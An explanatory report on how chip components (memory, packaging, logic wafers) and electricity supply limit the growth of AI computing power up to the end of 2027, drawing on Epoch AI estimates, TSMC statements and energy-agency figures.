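# Energy and chip shortages as limits on AI progress to the end of 2027

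## What has to be in place before AI computing power can grow?

Developers train and run modern artificial intelligence (AI) models on large numbers of specialised chips, which do many calculations in parallel. The computing power of those chips, usually shortened to compute, is one of the main inputs to AI progress. With more compute, a developer can train larger models, test more research ideas and serve more users. Making the chips depends on a small number of factories, and running them takes large amounts of electricity. In 2026, memory and chip-packaging capacity are scarce, and new data centres can wait years for a connection to the electricity grid. US export controls, which forbid sales of technology to certain countries or require a licence for them, also limit what Chinese developers can buy.

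Most public figures on chip sales, data-centre capacity and the size of training runs come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. It estimates them from financial reports, permits, satellite images and company statements. Chip companies seldom publish exact sales, so an error in Epoch AI's methods would affect much of the analysis that relies on its estimates.

### Units and uses of compute

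A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The largest estimate so far, according to Our World in Data, is about 940 septillion (9.4 × 10²⁶) FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Many of the newest leading models have no estimate, so larger runs may exist.

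A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. At that peak speed, 100,000 H100s would need about 55 days to do the arithmetic for training GPT-6 Astra. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely reach their peak speed.

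Analysts convert the many kinds of chip in use into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e. The measure leaves out how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, which matters a great deal for some work. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute, counted in 8-bit operations, grew only 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100e can therefore understate how much useful work the chips will do.

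Training is the computation that produces a model. Before the final training run, researchers test designs and data in many smaller runs, which use experimental compute. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests or do work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

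### Converting gigawatts into chips

Companies often describe their data centres by power draw. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, enough to supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Converting power into compute requires knowing how much power each chip accounts for in a working server. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its share of the server and the surrounding computing equipment brings the total to about 1,450 watts, excluding building cooling. The inputs in this table come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them by division.

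| Chip | Power per installed chip | H100e per chip | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 0.69 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 0.75 million |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1.21 million |

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about three H100-generation chips for every two of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. That mix gives about 0.95 million H100e per gigawatt, or about 1.8 million for 1.9 GW. Epoch AI's full model, which also accounts for older chips and uncertainty about what OpenAI's gigawatts include, gives a central estimate of 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. Roughly 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt is therefore a fair rule of thumb for a large Nvidia fleet at that date.

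The rule goes out of date quickly. Designers increase the arithmetic a chip does per watt by fitting more transistors onto it, improving its layout and letting it work with less precise numbers. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). This is why OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025 while its power capacity only roughly tripled. A site that can't get more electricity can still add compute by replacing its chips. Based on the figures in the table, replacing H100s with GB200s would provide about 75% more compute from the same power.

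Computing power per gigawatt also varies between sites. The New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100e on 1.1 GW, or only about 640,000 per gigawatt. It runs on Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Blackwell chips, and the 1.1 GW probably includes cooling and other building loads.

### From order to operation

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own chips and send the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. TSMC prints the processor circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon, using its densest processes. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* counts the 3 and 5 nanometre processes, both known as advanced nodes. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest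 patterns.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. They ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins them with the processor into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

There are few firm public figures for how long each of these factory steps takes, but the whole process takes on the order of months in existing factories. Contracts give an outer bound on a customer's wait. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to take about 3.5 GW of Google's chips, and that capacity starts to become available in 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Adding a new factory takes years.

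Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, or the cloud companies themselves, then build the packaged chips into racks. The most common Blackwell rack holds 72 chips with their processors and networking. Installation is quick by comparison. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites the cloud company CoreWeave, which put the time from delivery to paid use at about three months in May 2025 and at weeks by late 2025. Epoch AI assumes that six weeks to six months pass between a recorded sale and a working chip, partly because sellers may book revenue before the data centre receives the hardware.

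The racks need a building with power and cooling. An existing site can expand quickly. According to Epoch AI's records, the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100 equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025. A large new site often takes more than a year. Its grid connection, the permission and equipment to draw power from the public network, can take longer than everything else combined. PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Launch Report* (2025) gives queues of three to five years.

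These waits overlap, so the total delay is shorter than their sum. A developer who secured land and power in 2023 can install a chip within weeks of its delivery in 2026, while one who starts today with neither may receive chips before having anywhere to plug them in. For growth up to the end of 2027, the steps with the longest lead times depend largely on decisions companies have already made.

### The binding constraint

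Every working chip needs all of these inputs together, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Total output is therefore set by whichever input runs out first, the binding constraint. A compute calculator from Stanford expresses the idea as a formula:

supply growth = min(chips, memory, energy, network)

Suppose that in some year the world has enough processor wafers for 12 million H100e, enough packaging for 7 million, enough memory for 6 million and enough powered floor space for 9 million. It can bring 6 million into use. If memory makers double their output, the total rises only to 7 million, because packaging is then the smallest input. The extra 5 million H100e worth of memory can't be used until TSMC expands packaging, and even then powered floor space would limit the total to 9 million.

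The main limit on AI computing power has changed repeatedly. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in remarks reported by Longport that it was packaging a few years ago, then power, then data centres. PitchBook wrote in 2025 that power had replaced silicon as the primary constraint, whereas Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production late that year. These two judgements are compatible, because memory can limit how many chips the world makes while electricity limits how many a particular company can switch on in a particular place.

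The formula also leaves out the possibility of buyers taking an input from other users. The four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced processor wafers in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so they could still outbid phone and laptop makers for more. But they already used more than 90% of the packaging and HBM, by value, so additional packaging and HBM for AI has to come mainly from new capacity.

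### How fast compute has grown

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e in total, but fewer were running. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running by then, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

According to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the AI computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Sales grew faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips. Averages that include the rush are higher, such as an earlier Epoch AI estimate that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth shows some signs of slowing further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, because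 Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

More recent figures for Google's chips suggest the opposite. Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips amount to about 2 million H100e, twice the previous quarter's compute and a tenth of the compute that all designers had sold by the end of 2025. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to faster chips.

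Growth has come from the same two sources over longer periods. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers also grew 2.5-fold a year, with 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the performance per chip each year. A shortage of wafers, memory or power mainly limits the number of chips. Growth in performance per chip depends on design and could slow even without a shortage. Chips have gained a good deal of speed by moving from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, but Epoch AI sees little room to shrink the numbers further.

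For Nvidia, the largest seller in these totals, Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the number of chips by dividing reported revenue by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100 generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. An error of that size matters little to a trend in which quantities more than double every year, but the estimates for Amazon's chips are based on less evidence.

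### Slowdown, stall and redirection

When people say AI is running out of compute, they can mean a slowdown, a stall or a redirection. In a slowdown, the world's working stock of compute grows more slowly than before. In a stall, it stops growing. In a redirection, the same compute goes to a different use or user.

Growth in AI computing power is much easier to slow than to stop, because the stock keeps growing even if annual chip sales level off. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of that year were sold during it. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, to about 33 million, the total reaches about 53 million. If sales then stay at 33 million a year, the total still grows by about 60% in 2027 and nearly 40% in 2028.

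The stock of AI computing power would stop growing only if new installations did no more than replace worn-out chips. Epoch AI estimates that a chip lasts three to six years, and most of the world's AI chips are younger than that, so few are due for replacement by the end of 2027. Growth would stop in that period only if deliveries nearly ceased or the delivered chips could not be powered. Without power, chips would sit in warehouses while sales figures kept rising, which is a reason to track operating capacity as well as sales.

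Redirecting existing computing power can quickly change how much one developer has without changing the world total. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Companies also redirect computing power internally, which can be hard to notice when their total is growing. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024. Because its total compute had roughly quadrupled, the amount used for research and training must still have at least doubled.

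## Why are AI chips scarce, and when could supply catch up?

An AI chip needs logic dies (the silicon that does the arithmetic), high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Packaging was the scarcest of these in late 2024. Memory became scarcer during 2025, and in 2026 AI companies also ran short of logic wafers, which they had previously obtained by outbidding phone makers. All three shortages arise because factories take years to build and few companies make the machines inside them.

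### Making the three inputs

TSMC makes logic dies by building layers of transistors and wiring on a silicon wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, project a pattern onto it with light and etch away the unwanted material. Advanced chips have dozens of layers, so a wafer spends months in the factory. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest layers, while Applied Materials and Lam Research supply much of the equipment for the other steps. One missing machine can hold up the whole line, so a new chip factory, or fab, can produce nothing even when its building is finished and its clean rooms work. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced-node wafers, which leaves customers few alternatives. An interruption in Taiwan, where most of these fabs are, would affect nearly every AI developer.

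SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. They thin the memory dies, stack eight or more and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. A gigabyte of HBM takes up more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and a fault in one layer can ruin the stack. To make more HBM, a company must build new memory factories or produce less memory for everything else. The newest DRAM also needs EUV machines, so the memory makers and TSMC are waiting for the same equipment.

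In TSMC's CoWoS packaging, the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. Packaging lines cost less than wafer fabs and can expand faster. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase in two years. But equipment is taking longer to arrive, with lead times of eight months according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (October 2026). The report of a price increase comes from supply-chain sources, and TSMC has not confirmed it.

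### Epoch AI's component study

Epoch AI looked for the input that was holding back production in 2025 by comparing the world supply of each input with the amount that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon consumed. It took its estimates of how many chips each company sold and added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It then used each chip's design to work out how much silicon, memory and packaging those totals required, allowing for defective parts.

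Epoch AI drew its supply figures from different kinds of evidence. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from its 3 nm and 5 nm processes by estimated wafer prices and scaled up the result to include other manufacturers, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the market's value, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For packaging, it converted the monthly capacity estimates into a total of 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. It also allowed for production delays. TSMC finishes a logic die about 16 weeks before the completed chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, so many chips that shipped in early 2025 contained silicon from 2024. Epoch AI repeated the calculation with a range of plausible prices, yields and delays, and reported the median.

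The four designers' shares were more than 90% for packaging and HBM and about 12% for advanced logic. A large share alone doesn't prove a shortage. AI chips are almost the only products that use HBM, so their designers would buy most of it even in a glut. The behavior of buyers and sellers is stronger evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three memory makers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines, which customers rarely do when they can simply order the product.

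The same work breaks consumption down by quarter and shows the bottleneck moving. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Their share then fell to roughly 80–85% as TSMC expanded, which doesn't quite fit with the estimate of more than 90% for 2025 as a whole. Both estimates depend on chip sales that Epoch AI infers from company revenue.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer over the same months even though China, a major buyer, had largely left the market. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped $1.4 billion worth of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024, equal to about 8% of Micron's figure for the world market that whole year. New US export controls then stopped most of this trade and left Huawei short of memory for its own chips. American chip designers' demand grew by more than China's purchases fell, and by the second half of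 2025 they were using nearly all of the world's supply.

Memory also became the largest cost. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
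| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

HBM's share of costs in late 2025 is 60–67% if only the cost of memory is uncertain, and 54–73% if the estimates of all other costs are wrong in the opposite direction. Part of the rise comes from chips using more memory rather than from higher prices. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than twice as much as the H200. Using more memory per chip worsens a memory shortage even if the number of chips stays the same.

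### Why more wafers may add no chips

Suppose a chip needs two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one packaging slot, much like a large Blackwell chip, and that the world's factories can supply the following amounts in one month.

| Input | Needed per chip | Monthly supply | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 chips |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 3,200,000 | 400,000 chips |
| Packaging slots | 1 | 450,000 | 450,000 chips |

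Factories can complete 400,000 chips before they run out of memory. If TSMC doubles its wafer output, it will have 2 million dies, enough for a million chips, but chip output will stay at 400,000 and 1.2 million dies will go into storage. To make 500,000 chips, the industry needs another 800,000 HBM stacks and 50,000 packaging slots, but no wafers beyond TSMC's current output.

If memory and packaging supply each grew by 50%, there would be enough HBM for 600,000 chips and enough packaging for 675,000. The original wafers would still provide dies for only 500,000, so logic would become the bottleneck. A similar shift happened in part of the industry in 2026, though memory and packaging never became plentiful.

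### Did logic become the binding constraint in 2026?

Most AI chips in 2024 and 2025 used TSMC's 5 nm process or a close variant of it. Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 use 3 nm, and Nvidia's Rubin generation is moving to it too. On 3 nm, AI chips compete for production capacity with the newest phone and computer processors. Epoch AI's figure of 12% covers 3 nm and 5 nm together, so it is a poor measure of how crowded the 3 nm lines have become.

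AI is also increasing demand for other kinds of advanced chip. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that AI agents were reviving demand for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that sit alongside AI chips in a data centre (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei said that almost all companies that design CPUs are TSMC's customers, and the CPUs it makes for them use the same leading-edge processes as AI chips. He said TSMC works with customers to divide the available wafers so that the numbers of CPUs and AI chips stay in balance.

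An analyst who had assumed that demand for TSMC's 3 nm and smaller processes was 30–50% above supply asked Wei whether the true figure was much higher. Wei called the gap "very big" but declined to give a number. On the same call, Wei said that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." Wei also welcomed EMIB-T, a rival packaging technology from Intel, because customers who could get more packaging would buy more of TSMC's wafers. So for at least some customers in July, packaging was still a tighter limit than wafers.

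The wafer shortage had become more obvious by December. At a groundbreaking in Arizona on December 4, Wei told customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you," according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026). Packaging had not caught up either. In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) reported in September that 3 nm capacity, 2 nm capacity and CoWoS packaging were all in short supply, with Nvidia and Apple taking the largest allocations. Amazon had recently gained more 3 nm capacity for its own chips, so a company that designs chips in-house still has to compete for TSMC's capacity.

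Supplies of logic, memory and packaging now seem fairly close to balance. Logic is no longer as easy to obtain as it was in 2025, but the evidence does not show that it has replaced memory and packaging as the single binding constraint. Which input limits a company depends on its contracts. One with plenty of HBM may be waiting for wafers, while another may have wafers but be waiting for packaging. Expanding any one input therefore adds fewer chips than it would have a year earlier.

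TSMC's output has grown despite the shortage. In the second quarter of 2026, 3 nm accounted for 30% of its wafer revenue and 2 nm for 3%. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, gives 33% and 8% for the third quarter. Applying those shares to total revenue suggests that 3 nm sales rose by more than 25% between the two quarters and 2 nm sales roughly tripled, while 5 nm sales stayed flat. Revenue also depends on prices and product mix, but Morales (2026), in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*, reported that Wei had promised shareholders he would keep prices stable.

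TSMC is adding 3 nm capacity by building one new fab each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, and shifting work between older and newer lines. It also expects 2 nm output to double in 2027, according to 郑. Phone makers are among the first large users of 2 nm, and moving their newest processors to it should free some 3 nm capacity for AI chips.

A rough calculation shows how much of the world's advanced logic supply AI could need. An analyst on the July call cited a TSMC chart in which combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity grew about 25% a year up to 2027, and Wei replied that the plan was now bigger. Suppose supply grows 25% a year from 2025, when AI chips used 12% of it. If the amount of silicon in AI chips grows 1.6-fold a year, the rate at which leading supercomputers have added chips, AI will use about 20% of supply in 2027, and other users can still get more wafers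 than in 2025. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, as fast as computing power itself, AI will use 48%, and other users will get about 8% fewer wafers than in 2025. The 20% figure is too low because the number of dies per chip is growing, and the 48% figure is too high because chip designs are improving.

Packaging capacity should keep expanding quickly, though the figures are less certain because TSMC doesn't publish them. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a report in Taiwan's TechNews, gives an estimate of 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and a target of 260,000 by 2028. Some of the orders TSMC can't fill are going to the packaging company Amkor and the chipmaker UMC.

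Doubling the number of packaging wafers won't necessarily double the number of chips, because the packages themselves are growing. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the size of a reticle, the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that size. If every customer moved from five-reticle to nine-reticle packages, each package would take up 1.8 times as much area, so twice the wafers would yield only about 11% more packages. Computing power would rise by more than 11% because each package would hold more silicon and memory, but only if enough of both were available.

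### Broadcom and the smaller parts

Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips and also sells networking equipment, has described a wider set of shortages. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reported on December 4 that the company was short of optical components and printed circuit boards, and was also limited by the supply of wafers and advanced packaging. A finished chip is of little use without circuit boards, which connect it to everything around it, or optical components, which turn electrical signals into light so that servers can exchange data over fibre. The article doesn't quote Broadcom or say when the company made the statement, so it is weak evidence of how serious each shortage is.

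In June Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company had secured its supply for 2026 and 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *博通3QFY26 AI營收預估爆冷 陳福陽打消疑慮直言已確保今明兩年供應* (2026). He had a reason to reassure investors, because Broadcom's forecast for AI revenue had just disappointed them. In September Tan said Broadcom could ship "significantly more" than it forecast, according to Millward's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). The forecast was lower because supply was volatile and customers might not have data centres ready for the chips. In October Tan named capital as the biggest constraint, ahead of memory chips, according to KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*. These statements could all be true if Broadcom has secured enough parts for the growth it has promised but not for the extra orders it could win.

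TSMC has had similar problems with less prominent equipment. Wei said in July that testing machines had become scarce because some customers' products needed so many more of them. Power-management chips, which control the electricity supply inside a server, were also in short supply, even though manufacturers make them with decades-old processes.

### Why suppliers expand slowly

AI companies can raise their spending within months, but a new fab takes two to three years to build and equip. TSMC says it takes more than five years to develop a process and the products that use it and reach high-volume production. In January, the company planned to spend $52–56 billion on fabs and equipment in 2026, and in July it raised the figure by about 15%, to $60–64 billion. Wei said that part of the increase came from higher tool prices. By comparison, the four large designers' spending on components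 grew about 2.4-fold in 2025. Much of TSMC's 2026 spending will not produce finished chips until 2028 or later.

TSMC also doubts that all the demand its customers describe will appear. Wei told analysts that each customer was telling the truth as they saw it, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If three cloud companies each expect to win half of the same market, their orders will add up to one and a half times its size. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the buildings and server racks, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

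Overestimating demand is expensive because a half-empty fab costs almost as much to run as a full one. For example, when the pandemic boom in phones and PCs ended, memory prices collapsed, and the memory maker SK Hynix reported an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won for 2023.

Shortages are very profitable for chipmakers. In July, Wei spoke enviously of a memory company with a gross margin of 86%, meaning that production costs took only 14% of its revenue. TSMC's own margin was 67.7%. Such margins give memory makers a strong reason to build, but little reason to build so much that prices fall. Also in July, the trade group SEMI warned the Trump administration that interfering with memory prices or production could worsen a historic shortage (Sherri Wang, 2026, *SEMI warns Trump admin against meddling in memory market*). SEMI represents the chip industry, so its opposition to price controls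 is unsurprising. The offers to finance SK Hynix's expansion are a more direct remedy, because they move some of the risk of a glut from the supplier to the customer.

Even a supplier willing to take the risk has to wait for machines. Lisa Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* that Wei said in June that TSMC was short of equipment for advanced chips and that the toolmakers blamed shortages of their own components. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, nevertheless told investors in July that the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. In December, with executives from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience, Wei jokingly told TSMC's customers to press the toolmakers for wafers instead. The joke suited TSMC because it shifted blame away from the company. But TechSpot also links to a report that ASML itself doesn't expect to make enough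 machines to meet demand through 2028.

These accounts are consistent if TSMC ordered enough tools for its original plans and demand then outgrew those plans. If the toolmaker is waiting for parts, spending money on a second order won't make the machines arrive sooner.

### Higher prices for phones and PCs

Phones and PCs compete with AI for both wafers and memory, but competition for memory has had a much larger effect. Memory makers earn more from AI customers, so they have shifted production towards them and raised prices for everyone else.

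In July, TSMC reported weak demand for consumer electronics, which it blamed on rising component prices and economic uncertainty. Its revenue from smartphone chips fell by 4% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose by 20%. Higher memory prices affect cheap devices most because memory makes up a larger share of their cost.

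Manufacturers can reduce the increase by putting less memory in each device, as Wei predicted PC makers would. Prices may also be starting to steady. HP's finance chief expects memory costs to keep rising, but more slowly, according to a headline linked from Millward's September article.

Weaker demand for phones and PCs leaves more capacity for AI. This makes the AI shortage less severe than you would expect from the figures for new factories, though people buying ordinary electronics lose out. The shift is limited because a phone maker that has already cut its orders has less left to cut. Using the freed capacity also takes work, because a line that makes ordinary DRAM needs extra stacking and testing equipment to produce finished HBM.

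### When supply could catch up

No supplier has given a firm date for the end of the shortage. In June Wei said that supply and demand would eventually balance, because the companies involved "do not want to suffer the pain for a third consecutive year." By October Wei was less confident. According to 郑, Wei told analysts that customers were still raising their orders and that it was impossible to say whether the gap would widen or narrow. Estimates for individual inputs give a better idea of the timing.

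| Input | Estimate | Who made it, and when | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Shortage lasts through 2027 | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Sells no chips, but relies on industry reports |
| Advanced packaging | Capacity doubles between the end of 2026 and 2028 | TechNews, in AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026 | None evident, but TSMC does not publish these figures |
| 3 nm wafers | New fabs start volume production in the third quarter of 2027 and the first half of 2028 | TSMC, in 张, October 2026 | Wants to keep customers from moving to Samsung or Intel |
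| 2 nm wafers | Output doubles in 2027 | TSMC, in 郑, October 2026 | Same as for 3 nm |
| EUV and other ASML machines | Demand exceeds supply through 2028 | ASML, in TechSpot, 2026 | Benefits when customers order early |

EconoTimes likewise expects wafer and packaging supply to stay tight through 2027 and 2028, but it doesn't say who made the forecast. TSMC has a reason to overstate future supply, so that customers don't turn to a competitor, and a reason to understate it, so that they commit to orders early.

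The first of the new 3 nm fabs, in Arizona, will come too late to make much difference by the end of 2027. TSMC has finished the building, is installing the equipment and has moved the start of volume production forward to the third quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates that it takes 16 weeks to turn a die into a finished chip, so dies made in that quarter would ship as chips between late October 2027 and January 2028. Data centres would then need weeks or months to install them. New fabs also start with small volumes, and some of the Arizona wafers may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. The additional fab in Tainan, Taiwan, which TSMC announced in October, won't begin production until 2028.

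Most of the extra chips in 2027 will therefore have to come from existing fabs, converted 5 nm lines, expanded 2 nm production and capacity that phone and PC makers give up. A fall in AI demand would ease the shortage sooner. Wei expects demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030 but told analysts in July that it could dip before then.

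## Can data centres get enough electricity by the end of 2027?

The world will generate far more electricity in 2027 than its data centres can use, but developers often can't get it where or when they need it. The most common limit is the wait for a grid connection. Some regions also have too few power plants to meet demand during the few hours a year when it is highest.

### Four kinds of shortage

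"Power shortage" can mean too little energy over the year, too little generating capacity at peak hours, too little equipment to deliver power to the site, or a lack of local consent. Energy over a year is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW load uses one TWh in about six weeks.

Suppose a region has 100 GW of power plants. Its customers use 60 GW on average and 99 GW on the hottest afternoons. A developer wants to add a 2 GW data centre that runs day and night. It would use up to 17.5 TWh a year, which the existing plants could easily supply because many of them are idle most of the time. On the hottest afternoons, though, the region would be 1 GW short. If the nearest substation can carry only 300 MW, the data centre can't draw its full 2 GW at any hour. Even if the utility solves both problems, the county can refuse to allow construction.

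| Shortage | Does it limit AI before 2028? | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly energy | Hardly at all | No major data-centre market |
| Generation at peak hours | In some regions | The mid-Atlantic US, including Virginia |
| Delivery to the site | Widely | Most US markets, Dublin |
| Local consent | For sites that still need permits | Many US towns and counties |

### How much electricity data centres use

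The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that tracks energy use, estimates that data centres consumed 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. Their consumption rose by 17% from 2024, and that of AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In April 2026 the agency projected that data centres would consume 950 TWh in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook* in November projected about 1,000 TWh for the same year, according to Kitson (2026), *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

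These amounts are small next to the world's total consumption. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the IEA's totals as 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centres' share would therefore rise from 1.7% to 3%, and they would account for about a tenth of the growth. If their consumption rises at a steady rate, it will reach about 650 TWh in 2027. That increase of 165 TWh from 2025 would be about 7% of global growth over those two years.

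The load is more concentrated in the United States. Data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* projected between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The laboratory's more recent work projects nearly 12% by 2030, according to Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026). Total US electricity consumption is growing by close to 2% a year, more than twice the rate of the past decade, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. American utilities can produce that much more energy, much of it by running existing plants for more hours.

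Peak hours are harder to supply because existing plants are already running. NERC, which monitors the reliability of the North American grid, expects summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 GW over ten years, 69% more growth than it forecast a year earlier. In *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026), the insurance broker Howden calculates that power to data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown by 2%. The difference is less alarming than it looks, because data centres started from almost nothing and still took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. But Howden calculates that, at current growth rates, data centres would need about 110 GW from off-grid sources to hold that share until 2030, and it considers this unlikely.

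### Connection waits in Texas, Virginia and Dublin

Before connecting a large power plant or electricity user, a grid operator studies how the connection will change the flow of electricity and which lines, substations and transformers need upgrading. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the backlog of these studies is the main obstacle in the US, which has enough energy but can't deliver it. Grid operators mostly take requests in order of arrival, so a project that is ready to build can wait behind several that will never be built. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. For plants that opened in 2025, the median time from request to commercial operation was five years.

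Those figures are for power plants. Data centres go through a separate process that can be quicker, but they need many of the same transformers and substations, and some need the new plants too. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that developers typically ask for a gigawatt within two years. She expects 50–60% of projects to miss their one-to-two-year schedules.

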